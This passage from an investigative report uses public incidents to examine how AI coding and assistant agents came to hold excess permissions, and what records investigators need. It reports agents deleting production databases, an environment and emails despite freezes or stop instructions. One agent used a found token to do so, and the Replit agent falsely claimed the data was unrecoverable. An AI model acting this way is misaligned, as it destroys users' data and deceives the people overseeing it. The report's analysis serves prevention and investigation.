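Even if a narrower grant would have blocked the action, the damage might still have happened another way. Agents sometimes respond to a refusal by looking for another credential, so the investigator needs to know what else the agent could reach. Erosion is also seldom the only cause, because the agent has to attempt the action, and a missing backup can turn a short interruption into a permanent loss.

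### The AWS Cost Explorer dispute

In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that it lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Several employees also told the newspaper that this was the second recent disruption involving Amazon's AI tools. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that, according to the report, the tools had their operators' permissions and no second person had to review the changes.

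Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, not AI, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, but that doesn't establish whether an AI tool was involved.

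The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", which fits the report that Kiro had its operator's permissions. If Kiro did delete the environment, the interruption required both an agent that chose to do so and a role that allowed it. In that case, Amazon's explanation of "user error, not AI error", quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, is incomplete. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment too, but might not have chosen to. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the role.

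Neither account of the incident shows whether erosion was involved. A role could be "broader than expected" because someone widened it during an earlier problem, because its author made it too broad from the start, or because someone assigned the wrong role. Amazon hasn't published what the role originally allowed or when it changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the reported deletion relied on a permission added later. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion. But if the engineer needed that permission for other work, the fix would have been a separate, narrower account for Kiro.

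It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. The spokesperson said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. The engineer may have approved the deletion without realising what it would do, which would be a failure of review. Or the engineer may have changed the default, which might be erosion in the approval settings.

Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. A careful colleague might have rejected the deletion, but peer review doesn't by itself remove a permission from a role, and Amazon didn't say whether it had narrowed the role in this case.

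### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent had also kept changing code during a freeze, despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). Replit's apps used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. The agent therefore had write access to the live data from the start. Neither side describes granting it later, so the access was a design fault rather than erosion.

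Still, the agent could do more harm as the project went on. A deletion on the first day would presumably have done little damage, but by the ninth day the database held over a thousand people's records.

Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, since the agent only needed to write to a test database. Replit now gives each app separate test and production databases, and the agent can read a copy of the production database but can't modify the original. Changes to the test database's structure, such as a deleted table, still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them, so the protection still depends partly on the user reading the prompt.

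The agent also claimed that the data was unrecoverable, which was false. It said it deleted the data because it had "panicked", but an investigator shouldn't treat that as evidence of the cause. The Stack notes that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

### A token made for domain names

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) is the founder's account. The agent, running in the coding tool Cursor, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It then found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to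 delete the volume. The deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domain names. Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that Railway doesn't let customers limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Railway disputes part of this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

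Both accounts describe a token that was too broad when PocketOS created it. Aembit, a security vendor, discusses the case alongside a general claim that credentials gain permissions as people reuse them. That may be true of other tokens, but neither account mentions anyone adding permissions to this one later.

The agent's access may have widened even though the token's didn't. Once someone saved the token in a file the agent could read, the agent could do everything the token allowed. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS was already using the agent then. If it was, saving the token there let the agent delete production data without changing any role.

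It is less clear whether a narrower token would have helped. A token limited to the test environment would have stopped the deletion, but it could not have changed domain names on the live service. The token types Abdelwahab lists for scripts restrict where a token can act but not which operations it can perform, so a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the volume. The clearest fix would have been a token that could only change domain names.

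Railway later recovered the data. It also made volumes deleted through its API recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from the dashboard already were. This limits the damage from an over-broad token, whether it was too broad from the start or became so later.

### The inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. Willison (2026) quotes her explanation of what followed. The large inbox triggered compaction, in which software summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. The summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. It kept deleting them despite her messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to her computer to halt it.

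*AI agents don't need to break in. That's the real problem*, a post by Zitadel, which sells identity software, concludes that "the access never changed". That fits the session, in which the agent lost an instruction but gained no permission. What happened before the session is less clear. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained Yue's trust. If she connected her real inbox only after that, she widened the agent's access, and it used the added access to delete her emails. But Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* says that Yue had given the agent control of her personal computer, so it may have been able to reach the real inbox all along. In that case, only its task grew.

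Read-only access would have been enough for the agent to make suggestions, and it would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the summary left out. Yue intended to let the agent act on suggestions once she had approved them, so it would eventually have needed permission to delete. Temporary elevation would have suited that plan, because the agent would have received the extra permission only after her approval.

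### Cases that record the widening

The clearest public record of a user widening an agent's access involves a much smaller loss. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes how Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, then gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had expected Muse to keep asking him about offers, but later realised he had chosen "Always" when it asked for permission. Meta said the agent hadn't breached its privacy controls, but promised to make the prompt clearer.

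In this case we know who widened the access, and the harmful action apparently relied on the standing approval. If Muse had asked again, Robb could have refused the offer, though nobody knows whether he would have. Mint's account is second-hand and doesn't explain why Robb chose "Always". The incident was one consumer's mistake with an approval setting, not a case of a company's cloud role growing over months.

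A March 2026 incident at Meta also involved recently widened access, but for people rather than the agent. An employee asked an internal agent about a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on a forum without the employee's approval. The advice was wrong, and another employee followed it. Futurism reports that engineers could then see sensitive company and user data without authorisation for almost two hours. Meta said the agent had only answered a question. Restricting the agent's access to that data would not have prevented the exposure, because the employee who followed the advice made the change that exposed it.

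None of these cases documents the full sequence in Microsoft's account, from a read-only role to a broad grant that nobody reviews.

### What the cases can prove

An investigator can show that excess access contributed to one incident without knowing how common such access is. In the Replit case, the agent needed to write only to a test database but could also delete live data. That is good evidence for separating test and live databases, even though nobody had widened the agent's access. The AWS and PocketOS cases are weaker evidence for narrower permissions because it is unclear which narrower grants were practical.

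To learn whether surplus access makes incidents more likely, researchers would need to compare agents involved in incidents with agents that weren't. Suppose 40 of 50 agents involved in incidents had surplus access. If 80% of all agents have surplus access, incidents are equally common among agents with and without it. If only half have it, incidents are four times as common among agents with surplus access. Even that difference would not show whether the surplus access came from erosion.

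Public cases aren't a fair sample either. A deleted production database attracts more attention than a surplus permission that an agent never misuses. Companies may also prefer not to publish the history of a badly managed role. The lack of well-documented public cases therefore doesn't show that erosion is rare.

Surveys can overstate the evidence too. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* covers an August report that Enterprise Management Associates produced for Cequence Security, a vendor. Of the 202 IT and security leaders surveyed, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. Of those, 29.2% (about 19% of the whole sample) reported a measurable impact. The report calls the widening gap between agents' standing permissions and the permissions they need the "direct mechanism" behind the 65% figure.

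The survey figures don't establish that permission erosion caused the incidents. To do so, the survey would have to show that access had grown before the incidents and that the harmful actions used the added access. An agent can also act outside its intended scope with a permission it has always had, as Replit's agent did. Respondents may not know how much access their agents have. While 48.5% were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% said they gave agents least-privilege access.

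### The records an investigation needs

| Question | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| What access did the agent get at first? | The written purpose, the approver, every permission in the role on that date, the resources in its scope, and the tools and credentials the agent could reach |
| Who widened it, and why? | Dated changes to roles, groups, resources, tools, credentials, allow-rules and approval modes, with the person responsible, the reason and the intended end date |
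| Did the harmful action use the addition? | The exact operation, resource, time, account and credential, the grant that allowed the action, and any approval prompt with its answer |
| Would a narrower grant have stopped it? | The task instructions, the permissions the task needed, other credentials within reach, and the result of repeating the action under the narrower role on a disposable copy |

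Recording only a role's name isn't enough, because its permissions can change while the name stays the same. An investigator who finds "monitoring role" in both the first and the latest record could miss the 800 pairs that someone added in between. The action log should also distinguish the agent from the person whose account it uses. Otherwise, if an agent like Kiro works under an engineer's role, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them deleted the environment.

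Zitadel also recommends recording which user or organisation the agent acts for. In the inbox case, the investigator would also need the conversation before and after compaction, because the permission records wouldn't show that an instruction had disappeared. The agent's own account can't replace these records, since agents have given false information and left risky actions out of their reports.

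Many companies would struggle to provide even the log of actions. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action. Even a complete log would not be enough, because it could show that the monitoring agent deleted a database, but not that an engineer gave it the permission during an outage 14 months earlier.

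A company that deletes all its logs after a year would lose that engineer's reason while the broad role was still in force. It should keep the record of a grant as long as the grant lasts and for a set period afterwards. The permission history is much smaller than a log of everything the agent reads, so keeping it longer needn't cost much.

After an incident, the team should save a copy of the agent's permissions before correcting them. If access has to end immediately, the team can disable the account first, then copy its roles before changing them. Without that copy, a later investigator may find only the corrected 240-pair role and no record of the 760 pairs the team removed.

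Later edits to an incident report can also remove evidence. Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a different set of incidents. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about those incidents. Amazon said publicly that only one of them involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. The edit may have corrected a mistake or hidden an embarrassing fact. An investigator could find out which by comparing the saved versions of the document with the original logs.
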